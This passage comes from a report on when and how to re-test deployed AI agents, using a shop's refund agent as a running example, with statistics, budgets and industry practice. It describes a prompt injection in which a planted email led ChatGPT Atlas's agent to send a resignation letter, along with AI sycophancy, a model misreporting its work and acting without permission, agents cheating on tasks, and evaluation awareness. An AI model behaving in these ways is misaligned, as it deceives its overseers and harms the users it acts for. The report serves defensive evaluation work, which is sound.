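Repeating a test every week creates the same problem over time. If the shop compares each week's new results with a fixed standard at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes.

A tester who keeps adding results and stops as soon as the difference looks significant cannot rely on an ordinary confidence interval, which is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026). In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined a common monitoring method that repeats a standard test on the latest results whenever a new one arrives. The method raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

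Other methods stay valid however often someone checks the results. You can think of them as bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the agent normally pays 2% of bad test claims, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 4%. The shop starts with an imaginary stake of £1. Each time the agent pays a bad claim, the shop doubles the stake (4/2). Each time the agent refuses one, the shop multiplies the stake by 96/98, which shrinks it by about 2%.

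While the true rate stays at 2%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is:

(0.02 × 2) + (0.98 × 96/98) = 1

By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches £20 is then at most one in twenty. The shop can check after every claim and raise an alarm if the stake reaches £20. The alarm takes roughly 400 claims on average if the rate is 4% from the start, and about 90 if it is 8%.

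The bet works less well if the change comes late. After 1,000 claims with no change, a typical stake has shrunk to a fraction of a penny, and recovering the loss at a 4% rate would take about 800 more claims. The shop can restart with £1 each month, but every restart brings another chance of a false alarm. Raising the alarm threshold to £240 keeps the total chance of a false alarm across 12 restarts at 5%, though detecting a rise to 4% then takes over 700 claims. The shop also has to know the normal rate. If that rate is really 2.5%, the stake may eventually grow enough to trigger an alarm even though the agent hasn't changed.

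Li used a more flexible version of this bet, with adjustable stakes. It raised false alarms on about 3% of unchanged streams.

### When the grader changes

All of these calculations assume that the grader stays the same. Suppose the true rate of improper refunds is 2% in both March and June. The March grader catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, so it flags 2.8% in total. The June grader catches 95% and wrongly flags 2%, so it flags 3.9%. The measured rate has risen by about 40%, and grading more conversations would not correct the error.

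*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common assumption that newer graders are stricter by having old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient. The new Gemma model seemed stricter, but the difference (*p* of about 0.045) was not significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for eleven checks. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a separate, relevant assessment of each, so someone reading a few of its explanations might have noticed nothing wrong.

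The remedy depends on how the grader has changed. If it has become a little stricter about everything, the shop can adjust the old scores. If it ranks conversations in a different order, no adjustment will help, and the shop has to grade the old conversations again. If it hardly distinguishes between conversations, the shop should keep the old grader. Zhang and Yang suggest checking which of these has happened before using a new grader, with about 200 grading calls on a fixed set. They settled on their exact thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the thresholds also gave sensible results for two later pairs of models. The check has to use the shop's own kind of material, since the Mistral model that failed on proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

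A much smaller set may reveal large changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that an upgrade within one model family moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and that re-scoring 20 fixed essays caught four of five such shifts. One model also became unavailable partway through the study, so the shop should run the old and new graders side by side while it still has both. Having one grader score each conversation several times can't replace this comparison, because averaging makes the scores more stable but doesn't remove the grader's bias.

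#### Finding out whether the agent or the grader changed

In Li's method, the current grader keeps re-scoring a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, while it scores new work. A change in the agent can't affect the anchors, so if their scores shift, the grader has changed.

In Li's main set-up, the grader re-scored one of 200 anchors for every five new items. This set-up detected a real switch between two Gemini models in all 60 trials on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one re-score for every 20 new items, the method detected the switch in only 4 of 60 trials on each dataset.

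Too few anchors can lead to a wrong diagnosis, which can be worse than a missed alarm. When Li made the grader much harsher, scores on new work fell, and the small set of anchors often showed the change too late. As a result, the method attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 trials on the first dataset, although only the grader had changed. Waiting longer before assigning a cause also helps. In trials with a realistic harsher grader, waiting for up to 300 items gave the right answer in 110 of 120 cases.

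If both the agent and the grader change, Li's method is designed to attribute the change to the grader. The shop then has to regrade the agent's recent conversations with a grader it trusts before it can rule out a problem with the agent. Anchors for a refund agent also need many clean conversations. With only 100, the difference between the March and June graders' false-alarm rates would be a single conversation. Running both graders on a few thousand ordinary conversations would measure that difference much better.

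OpenAI recalculated GPT-5's results on older tests in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* because the graders had changed since the model's original safety report.

### Confirming a change before reversing a verdict

An alarm should start an investigation. For the shop, it might go like this:

1. Staff check the records for a simple explanation, such as a new grader, a courier outage or a typing mistake.
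2. They write new claims, and decide in advance how many to run and what result would count as a change.
3. They run the old and new configurations on the same claims, alternating between them, so that any change on the supplier's servers affects both.
4. One grader labels all the conversations, and staff check its flags without knowing which version produced them.
5. They change the verdict only if the second test shows the same problem.

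Typing mistakes are worth checking for. OpenAI's researchers had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns when it was 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the mistake would have made a rise of about a fifth look like a fourfold increase.

The first result may be high by chance, as with the worst of several test versions. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a change to an agent seemed to raise its score on one task by 0.300. When the old and new versions ran the task again, both scored 0.800 every time.

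Confirmation also removes most of the false alarms that come from checking many categories. With 20 independent checks at the 5% level, the shop will get one false alarm on average. If it repeats each alarming check on new data at the same level, the chance that any false alarm is confirmed is about 5%. But the shop will also miss more real changes, because two tests with 80% power each will both detect a real change only 64% of the time. Enlarging the second test to about 1,880 conversations per version gives it 95% power to tell 2% from 4%, which raises the combined chance to 76%.

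Antivirus labels sometimes flip for a day and then flip back, which is a good argument for this kind of patience. But a second test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the agent is fine, especially if the test was small. The shop needs a third verdict, "unresolved", as well as "passed" and "failed". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) recommends making someone responsible for any remaining uncertainty and setting conditions under which the existing evidence expires. For the shop, that might mean making the head of customer service responsible for the unresolved finding and having the current approval lapse after 30 days or at the next model update.

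### Choosing a response

The shop can limit the damage before it confirms the fault. Suppose sending all refunds to staff for two days would cost £300, and the suspected fault, if real, would cost £2,000 in that time. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 300/2,000, or 15%. If the alarm is false, the shop can easily restore the agent's permission to handle refunds, much as a quarantined file can be restored.

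The responses below run roughly from mildest to most severe, although the shop may need several at once:

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a detector for the behaviour | One credible case | The agent can keep doing harm while staff gather evidence |
| Change the instructions | Several cases with a common cause, and a test of the new wording | The new wording may affect other decisions |
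| Remove a tool or permission | One serious case, or a plausible way for one to happen | Honest customers wait longer |
| Return to an earlier version | A side-by-side test in which the earlier version does better | The shop loses later improvements, including security fixes |
| Suspend the agent | Signs of serious harm that narrower measures can't reliably stop | Staff have to do all of its work |
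| Notify users and deployers (businesses that use the agent or model) | Confirmed harm, or a danger they can reduce themselves | An early warning may be wrong, or may teach fraudsters the trick |

Notification comes last because the shop can't take it back, but the shop shouldn't always wait for the other measures to fail first. A customer whose address has leaked may need to know before the shop understands why it leaked.

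#### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI used two of these responses within days when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025, and watched early use and feedback for the next two days. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

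Changing the instructions first made sense because it was fast and OpenAI already had a complete fix on the way. As the only response, it would have been riskier, because the company believed the fault came from training, where several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined badly. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

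More data of the same kind would probably not have prevented the release. The small user trial measured whether people liked the model, and a larger trial would have measured that more precisely. The expert testers' doubts were the useful warning, but OpenAI overruled them. It has since said it will block releases on the basis of such judgements even when the numbers look good, and it has added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

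#### Newer cases

Anthropic took longer to identify the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. It says the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's staff traced the 3% drop to the new limit on response length by removing individual lines from the instructions and re-running the tests.

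InfoQ adds that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds of the product than customers had. The shop could make the same mistake if it confirmed a fault on a test copy with an empty memory. For future changes that might make the model less capable, Anthropic plans gradual releases and "soak periods", in which it observes a change before releasing it widely.

OpenAI acted earlier with GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling the release it had planned for October 2026 and so avoiding a public rollback like the one for GPT-4o. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the decision. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes continued with a task without asking permission. A single overall score might have hidden these two declines behind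 the improvement, which is a good reason to set a separate limit for each serious category.

### Testing the fix on cases it hasn't met

Suppose the shop confirms that its agent pays 8% of bad claims when a customer's AI agent keeps repeating the request. Staff read the failed conversations and add an instruction that repetition is not evidence. Running the same claims again won't show whether the shop's agent now resists a customer who rephrases the request each time or says a colleague has already approved it.

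Someone who hasn't seen the new instruction should therefore write 300 new claims, with different goods, wording and numbers of requests. The shop then runs both the old and the repaired configurations on them. If the old one pays about 24 and the repaired one pays none, the repaired agent's failure rate on claims like these is probably below 1%. If the old one also pays none, the new claims don't trigger the fault, so the test provides no evidence about the repair.

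Some of the claims should be honest ones that the customer has a good reason to repeat, such as when the agent misread the order number. With the fraud test alone, an agent that refuses everyone who asks twice would get a perfect score. If the repaired agent passes both tests, the shop can give it a tenth of real conversations for a week, keep the old restriction on the rest, and check the transcripts before giving it more.

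OpenAI has turned finding and fixing faults into a continuous cycle for the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the cycle:

1. A language model trained as an attacker writes a malicious instruction.
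2. A simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, including its reasoning, which outside attackers can't see.
3. The attacker revises the instruction and tries again, often several times.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the successful attacks, concentrating on those that the current version fails to resist.
5. It also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards.

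In one case, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it found the email and sent the letter. In December 2025, after the attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a newly trained agent with stronger safeguards.

Running the attacker against the repaired agent is a natural way to produce unseen variants, because the attacker will search for whatever still works. But an agent that has trained against the same attacker for many rounds may have learned that attacker's patterns. A different attacker, or a group of people, would be a fairer final test. OpenAI gave no success rates for attacks before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. The company doesn't expect to solve prompt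 injection completely, and it advises users to stay logged out of sites the agent doesn't need, check the agent's requests for confirmation and give it narrow tasks.

### Finding other agents with the same fault

An antivirus vendor can search every customer's computer for a malicious file's hash, but the shop has to start from its configuration records and work out which of its agents might share a behaviour. Suppose a second agent answers emails and hands out vouchers. If it uses the same model, the same instructions about difficult customers or the same stored notes, it may give in to repeated requests too.

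If two agents use the same model, that is some evidence, but not proof, that they share a fault. The faults in Claude Code also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but Anthropic says they did not affect its API, which offered the same models. The three affected products shared the software and instructions that had changed. Searching for every agent that used those models would have turned up many unaffected ones, and checking only Claude Code would have missed the other two products.

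The shop can run its new grader on the second agent's old transcripts, then adapt the confirmed cases and test the agent directly. This agent can't pay refunds, so replaying the refund claims might miss the fault. The customer in the test should press it for a voucher instead. If the shop has many agents, it can start with those that share the suspected cause and can do the most harm, then add a few that have nothing in common with the first agent, in case it has misidentified the cause.

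Looking for faults before they affect anyone is also worthwhile. After fixing the Claude Code bug, Anthropic gave its automated code reviewer the changes that had introduced it. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. A company with a better reviewer could use it to recheck code that an earlier reviewer approved.

If the fault seems to come from the model, the shop should remove customers' details and send the supplier the failed conversations, the configuration record and the measured rates. The supplier knows which other businesses use that model. Those businesses would still have to run their own tests, because their instructions and permissions may prevent the fault or make it worse.

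## Deciding when to re-test and what to spend

The shop can't afford to run every test every week, so it needs rules for when to test. The rules have to cover all four reasons a passing result can be unreliable: the agent has changed, its surroundings have changed, testers have learned of a new kind of failure, or the result was misleading from the start because the agent behaved differently under test than in use.

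### Five grounds for a re-test

The shop can re-test because a set date has arrived, because someone has changed the agent, because something has gone wrong, or because someone has discovered a new attack or failure. It can also pick dates or conversations at random. Each ground catches different problems:

| Ground | Changed agent | Changed surroundings | New kind of failure | Different behaviour under test |
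| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Yes, even silent changes, but late | Yes, if the test claims resemble current ones | Only if staff have updated the test | No, if the test conditions stay the same |
| Change in the agent | Yes, if the shop knows about it | No | No | No |
| Incident | Yes, after the harm | Yes, after the harm | Yes, after the harm | Yes, after the harm |
| New attack or failure | No | No | Yes | No |
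| Random selection | Sometimes | Yes, if staff read real conversations | Sometimes, if they read without a fixed checklist | Yes, if the tests are unannounced |

Incidents can expose any kind of problem, but only if someone notices them. A customer who talks the agent into an improper refund, for example, won't complain. Random selection doesn't depend on complaints, but it rarely finds uncommon problems.

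The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, advice for organisations that buy AI systems, combines several of these grounds. It recommends yearly reassessment of systems that pose a substantial risk. It also calls for a full new assessment if an update changes how the system makes decisions, if the buyer applies the system to new uses or groups of people, if it behaves unexpectedly or shows bias, or if relevant laws or policies change. The list doesn't include random checks or a trigger for attacks discovered on other organisations' systems, so the shop should add both.

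A full assessment after every change would be too expensive for a shop that rewords its agent's instructions every month. With good configuration records, staff can repeat only the tests whose results the change could affect.

### How long one company's results stayed useful

*Reliability of AI Agents*, an October 2026 study by Liu Zhang and Mark Esposito, estimates how quickly test results went out of date for one deployed agent. The agent, Zara, conducts roughly 32,000 to 91,000 job interviews a week by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored recordings of 2,611 interviews in 14 batches, about one a fortnight. They used a nine-part checklist covering issues such as delays, interruptions and frozen video.

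Scores depended more on the reviewer than on the date. One reviewer scored part of every batch. Another joined in late May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between interviews). As a result, the firm's raw averages barely changed over the five months. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

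The stricter reviewer was much harsher about delays, agreed with the other about frozen video, and flagged fewer critical failures, so adding a fixed amount to all of that reviewer's scores would not have solved the problem. The gap between the two also ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations between batches, so the adjusted scores are better evidence of a trend over months than of the agent's quality in any one fortnight. If the shop has several people check its agent's conversations, at least one of them should work on every batch, and two people should check some of the same conversations.

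The agent's adjusted score also changed when Micro1 had recorded no release. The firm released three changes that could affect the agent's behaviour, but the largest jump in the score, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the most recent release. Someone may have changed a setting that the code records don't cover, or the supplier may have changed the model without changing its name. The candidates may also have been different, since the share of interviews for software jobs had risen that spring. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

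To work out how long a result stays useful, Zhang and Esposito estimated how far the score might have moved since the last test. They measured this uncertainty as a variance, which is the square of a standard deviation. Unexplained movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 in a week, so the uncertainty grew by about 0.0074 a week. They then asked when it would be as large as the biggest change they had seen around a release, which was 0.20 standard deviations. If *P* is the uncertainty just after a test, *q* is the weekly growth and *D* is the size of change that matters, the number of weeks is:

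(*D*² − *P*) / *q* = (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074 ≈ 5

After five weeks without a test, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as the one around its biggest release had occurred, but the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 1 to 21 weeks. Once the researchers allowed for the releases and the jump in late May, they could detect no steady drift or other movement in the overall score. The five-week figure therefore depends heavily on a single unexplained jump at one firm, and the shop shouldn't adopt it, just as it shouldn't adopt the three-week interval from malware research.

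Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which is some independent evidence that the improvement was real. It isn't conclusive, because the firm was recruiting from different sources by the summer and the new candidates may have been more or less willing to complain.

### A formula for the interval

Frequent tests cost money, but infrequent ones leave the shop acting on outdated results. Zhang and Esposito adapt a rule from factory quality control to find the interval with the lowest total cost. It uses four quantities:

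- *c* is the cost of one test.
- *h* is the number of weeks between tests.
- *q* is the weekly drift, measured as a variance.
- *k* is the weekly loss per unit of uncertainty. In practice, this is what a business would lose each week if its estimate of the agent's quality were wrong by one standard deviation.

Suppose each test is accurate enough that almost no uncertainty remains just after it. The uncertainty then grows by *q* each week and averages *qh*/2 over the interval. The total weekly cost is:

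*c*/*h* + *kqh*/2

A longer interval lowers the cost of testing and raises the loss from drift. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

*h* = √(2*c* / (*kq*))

For example, suppose a large retailer pays $4,000 for each test, *k* is $20,000 and *q* is 0.02. The best interval is √(8,000/400) = √20, or about 4.5 weeks. Other intervals would have these weekly costs:

| Weeks between tests | Testing | Loss from drift | Total |
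| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $2,000 | $400 | $2,400 |
| 3 | $1,333 | $600 | $1,933 |
| 4.5 | $889 | $900 | $1,789 |
| 6 | $667 | $1,200 | $1,867 |
| 9 | $444 | $1,800 | $2,244 |

Testing every six weeks costs only 4% more than testing every 4.5 weeks, so rough estimates of the inputs are usually good enough. If the agent drifts four times as fast, with *q* at 0.08, the best interval halves to about 2.2 weeks. A retailer that didn't notice and kept testing every 4.5 weeks would pay about 25% more than necessary.

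The drift in the formula should leave out movement caused by recorded releases, because the retailer knows when those happen and can test after each one. The loss, *k*, is harder to estimate. Zhang and Esposito didn't know *k* or the full cost of a batch for micro1, so they didn't calculate the firm's best interval.

#### Whether anyone can act on the result

The formula assumes that the business will fix what it finds. A test is worth nothing if staff would do the same thing regardless of the result. Micro1 got new findings every fortnight but released only three changes in five months, which suggests that it lacked repairs more than information, though it may have preferred to release changes in batches.

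An example adapted from the study shows how the value of a test depends on the capacity for repairs. Suppose an agent has two suspected faults. Exactly one is real and will cost $10,000, and each repair costs $1,000. The staff may have time for no repairs, one or two:

| Repairs staff can make | Expected gain without a test | Gain with a test | Value of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
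| One | $4,000 | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| Two | $8,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 |

If staff have time for only one of two possible repairs and no test to show which is needed, they have to guess, and they will be wrong half the time. If they have time for both, they can make both without testing, so a test would only save them the unnecessary repair. A shop that already has a backlog of confirmed faults should probably pay for repairs before more tests.

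#### Rare catastrophes

The formula describes gradual drift, but a similar rule works for sudden faults that a test can reliably detect. The business replaces *kq* with the weekly chance of a fault appearing multiplied by the weekly loss until someone finds it. If the retailer has a 2% chance each week of developing a fault that costs $20,000 a week, the best interval is again about 4.5 weeks.

Neither version works well for rare catastrophic failures. Suppose one conversation in a million leads the agent to publish the retailer's entire customer database. A test of 500 conversations has a 0.05% chance of triggering it, and even weekly tests have less than a 3% chance of triggering it in a year. Finding the fault soon after a real leak would also do little good, since the retailer can't make the data private again.

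The money would be better spent on preventing the agent from reading the whole database and on searching for inputs that make it leak data. The formula also uses only average losses, so losing $1,000 a week for 5,000 weeks counts the same as losing $5 million in a day.

### When the large developers re-test

The three leading US developers have published timetables for reviewing their models. The timetables focus on catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and don't cover how well a particular business's agent follows its refund policy.

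| Developer | By date | After a change or new evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months | Publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI | Decides every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models | Reassesses a model if something materially undermines the case for its safety, such as further training or a serious incident |
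| Google DeepMind | Carries out "periodic" misalignment assessments of models above a certain capability level, with no stated interval | Reassesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier judgement |

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also requires an outside organisation to check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Another report after six months won't solve that problem if it relies on the same kinds of test.

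Strict deadlines can leave too little time to test well. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, using the extra time to improve its methods for bringing out the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. That is a reasonable argument for a longer interval, but a deadline puts little pressure on a company that can extend it after missing it.

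OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the company to skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under an EU code of practice. OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed. The framework treats a one-off capability test as a lower bound because better scaffolds may later bring out more, which means an unchanged model can become more dangerous after it passes.

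Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties re-testing mostly to changes in capability. After each round of further training, staff check whether the model has improved enough to need another full assessment. They may test more often if progress is faster than expected, and they can revise their conclusions after monitoring models in use. The company reviews the framework at least once a year.

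A scheduled report does not necessarily involve re-testing. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to include evaluation results for every model it covers, but doesn't require staff to run the evaluations again. OpenAI's six-monthly decision can result in no new testing. None of the three timetables includes tests on random dates.

The developers handle newly discovered attacks separately from their scheduled reports, which makes sense because new attacks can appear between reports. OpenAI commits in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to reassessing its safeguards if new evidence emerges. Anthropic says it tests its safeguards continually and pays outsiders to find ways round them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it has also built an automated system for finding attacks.

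These timetables may soon change. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the attack on Hugging Face, that it will revise its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during both training and deployment.

### A yearly budget for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent handles 40,000 conversations a year, staff time costs $40 an hour, and the model costs $3 per million tokens it reads and $15 per million it writes. Model prices vary and change often, so the shop should replace the last two figures with its supplier's current prices.

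The cost of each test depends on how much the models have to read and write:

- **Grading a transcript.** The grader reads 6,000 tokens, including the rubric, and writes 500. This costs about 2.5 cents.
- **Replaying one response.** The agent may call the model four times as it looks up the order and checks the policy. If it reads 32,000 tokens in total and writes 2,000, the replay costs about 13 cents, or 15 cents with grading.
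- **Running a whole simulated conversation.** The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on its 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. That average includes long programming and science tasks, so it is probably too high for a refund conversation, but it gives the shop a cautious estimate.

Human reviewers cost more than model graders. Micro1 spent an average of $7,806 a month on reviewers for six months. If that covered all 3,521 recordings they scored, including 910 from versions not yet released, each recording cost about $13. The shop's staff can read a short text conversation in about five minutes, which costs $3.33. That is about 130 times the cost of having a model grade it.

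A fairly thorough programme might look like this:

| Activity | Work in a year | Models and purchases | Staff time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks for silent changes | Hourly one-token checks and three fixed conversations a day | $2,000 | 10 hours | $2,400 |
| Transcript search | Grade all 40,000 conversations once, search an archive of 10,000 for six new kinds of failure, and have staff read 3,000 | $2,600 | 250 hours | $12,600 |
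| Replay | Four rounds of 2,000 conversations, each with two versions of the agent | $2,400 | 60 hours | $4,800 |
| Announced live tests | Eight rounds of 500 claims, four by date and four after major changes | $7,400 | 120 hours | $12,200 |
| Unannounced live tests | 20 claims a month, with $10 of unrecoverable costs for each order | $2,400 | 120 hours | $7,200 |
| Confirming two alarms | 1,140 new claims for each of two versions, twice | $8,400 | 80 hours | $11,600 |
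| **Total** | | **$25,200** | **640 hours** | **$50,800** |

Staff time accounts for about half of the total cost, so halving model prices would reduce the total by at most a quarter. The least reliable figure is the $1.84 per simulated conversation. If each conversation cost 40 cents instead, the total would fall to about $37,000.

The budget leaves out building the replay software, which could take an engineer several weeks in the first year, and monitoring that can stop the agent during a conversation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its tool-using models in research adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running them. It uses several stages, starting with detectors that need little computation and check every token, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the shop spent $12,000 a year running its agent, the same proportion would add $2,400.

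#### Whether the budget is worth it

Suppose an unnoticed fault raises improper refunds from 2 to 8 per 1,000 conversations. Over a year, the shop would pay 240 more improper refunds. At $60 each, it would lose $14,400, less than a third of the cost of the full programme.

The shop has other reasons to test. The agent might refuse honest customers or leak their addresses, and fraudsters who discovered a weakness could use it repeatedly. Thirty fraudulent refunds a day would cost the shop $50,400 in four weeks. But a daily limit on total refunds would reduce that danger at almost no cost, so the shop should set one before it pays for more tests.

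The interval rule for sudden faults gives a similar answer. An announced round of 500 claims costs about $1,520, including staff time. If there is a 2% chance each week of a fault that costs $277 a week, the best interval between rounds is:

√(2 × 1,520 / (0.02 × 277)) ≈ 23 weeks

On refund losses alone, the shop therefore needs only about two announced rounds a year by date, in addition to tests after major changes.

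A smaller programme could keep the checks for silent changes and the searches by the grader, but have staff read 50 conversations a month instead of 250. With two announced rounds scheduled by date, two after the largest changes, and three unannounced claims a month, it would cost about $14,200 a year, not counting any alarms. It would pay for itself through refunds alone only if it prevented almost all of the $14,400 loss every year. With so few unannounced claims, the shop would also be unlikely to notice that its agent behaved differently under test, unless the difference was large.

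Zhang and Esposito suggest also judging a budget by how much of an improvement the testing would have to cause to pay for itself. In September 2026, micro1 received an estimated 428 fewer tickets about interviews than it would have if they had kept pace with technical tickets. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the review programme would need to have caused 18% of that reduction to pay for itself. At $25 a ticket, it would need to have caused 73%.

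This calculation is useful, but it doesn't show that the programme paid for itself. It had no comparison group of interviews without testing, September was a favourable month, and the cost excludes the engineers' time. A company could get a better answer by recording which finding led to each repair and varying how intensively it tests from one period to another.

### Why re-scanning a file is so much cheaper

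ReversingLabs reprocesses more than 8 million files a day. Having a language model grade that many transcripts at 2.5 cents each would cost about $200,000 a day.

Matching signatures takes far less computing than having a language model interpret a conversation. A scanner with unchanged signatures also normally gives the same answer each time it scans a file, so the vendor doesn't need hundreds of runs to estimate a failure rate. The vendor can usually update a verdict without anyone reading the file.

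The vendor can also spread its costs across all its customers, because its verdict on a file applies to every copy. The shop's findings about its agent, however, may not apply to another shop's agent.

Businesses can still share some of the costs:

- **Checks for silent model changes.** One organisation can monitor a model and alert everyone who uses it, as long as they get the same version from the same servers.
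- **Tests of the model and scaffold.** The suppliers can run these once for all their customers, although each customer still has to test the complete agent.
- **Descriptions of new failures.** A shop that discovers a new trick can share it, and others can search their own transcripts.
- **Graders and rubrics.** Shops can start from a common rubric and adapt it, then check the grader on their own conversations.
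- **Test claims.** A trade association could write claims that many shops could use, with room for each shop's products and policy.

Vo and colleagues make tests reusable by writing checks with placeholders, which the software fills with current values from the company's systems before each test. One set of 104 checks worked for two versions of the instructions, two scaffolds and three models. A shop could similarly write a check that compares each refund with the price of the order, whatever that price is. The researchers haven't yet shown that their checks keep working when the company's tools change.

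Their software also helps staff diagnose failures by grouping together checks that failed because of the same earlier mistake. On average, this reduced 6.34 failed checks per run to 2.65 starting points for staff to investigate, though the researchers didn't confirm that the starting points were the real causes.

The more shops use the same test claims, the more likely those claims are to end up in a model's training data or reach people who would use them for fraud, so each shop still needs some private claims. Each shop also has to pay for its own unannounced tests and for staff to read its customers' conversations. Together, these two expenses make up about a third of the full budget.

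## Who can re-test: access and legal duties

An antivirus vendor can re-test a file at any time because it has its own copy and needs no permission from the file's author. Nobody can re-test the refund agent that freely. The developer has the model, the shop has the order records and the login for the payment system, and only the customer knows what happened to the vase.

### What each party can reach

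This table assumes a closed model, which businesses can use only through the developer's servers:

| Party | Interface | Transcripts | Reasoning | Weights | Tools and live environment | Re-tests it can run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Yes | Those its contracts let it keep | In full | Yes, including old versions | Only for its own products | Searches across many customers, replays of the model's responses, study of its internal activity |
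| Shop | Yes | All it has kept | Usually a summary or nothing | No | Yes | Searches, replays, changed conditions and shadow runs with the whole agent |
| Customer | The shop's chat window | Their own | No | No | Only through the agent | Repeating a request |
| Researcher with an ordinary account | Yes | Their own test runs and public collections | Usually a summary or nothing | No | An imitation | Live tests of the model, checks for silent changes |
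| Evaluator working with the developer | Yes, sometimes with safeguards off | Those the developer hands over | Sometimes in full | Rarely | Sometimes the developer's internal tools | Most tests of the model, few of any customer's agent |

Only the shop can connect the model to real orders and payments, so it can run more kinds of re-test on its agent than anyone else. But it can't see other businesses' agents, and may mistake a fault in the model for a fault in its own instructions. The developer may notice that agents at hundreds of companies have started giving in to repeated requests, but it can't look up whether a particular customer deserved a refund.

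EU data protection law entitles customers to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which would normally include their conversations with its agent. A consumer group could collect copies from volunteers and search them, although customers who talked the agent into an improper refund are unlikely to volunteer.

Access to transcripts and reasoning may also become less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests.

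### Models with downloadable weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can keep a copy and run any test on it without asking permission, much as an antivirus vendor can with a file. They can also read the model's internal activity, which a closed model's interface doesn't expose.

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published tests of R1-0528, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released four months earlier. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's help to run the tests, which found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

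Acting on a re-test result is much harder when the model's weights are public. The developer of a closed model can repair or withdraw the version on its servers, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and the developer doesn't know who has them. A warning that identifies the weights by their hash will miss any copy that someone has trained further, because training changes the hash. The developer also can't search transcripts for new faults when the conversations never pass through its servers.

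### Tests by outsiders with ordinary access

Outsiders can test a closed model by paying for access like any other customer. A recent example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark tests 20 models on 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

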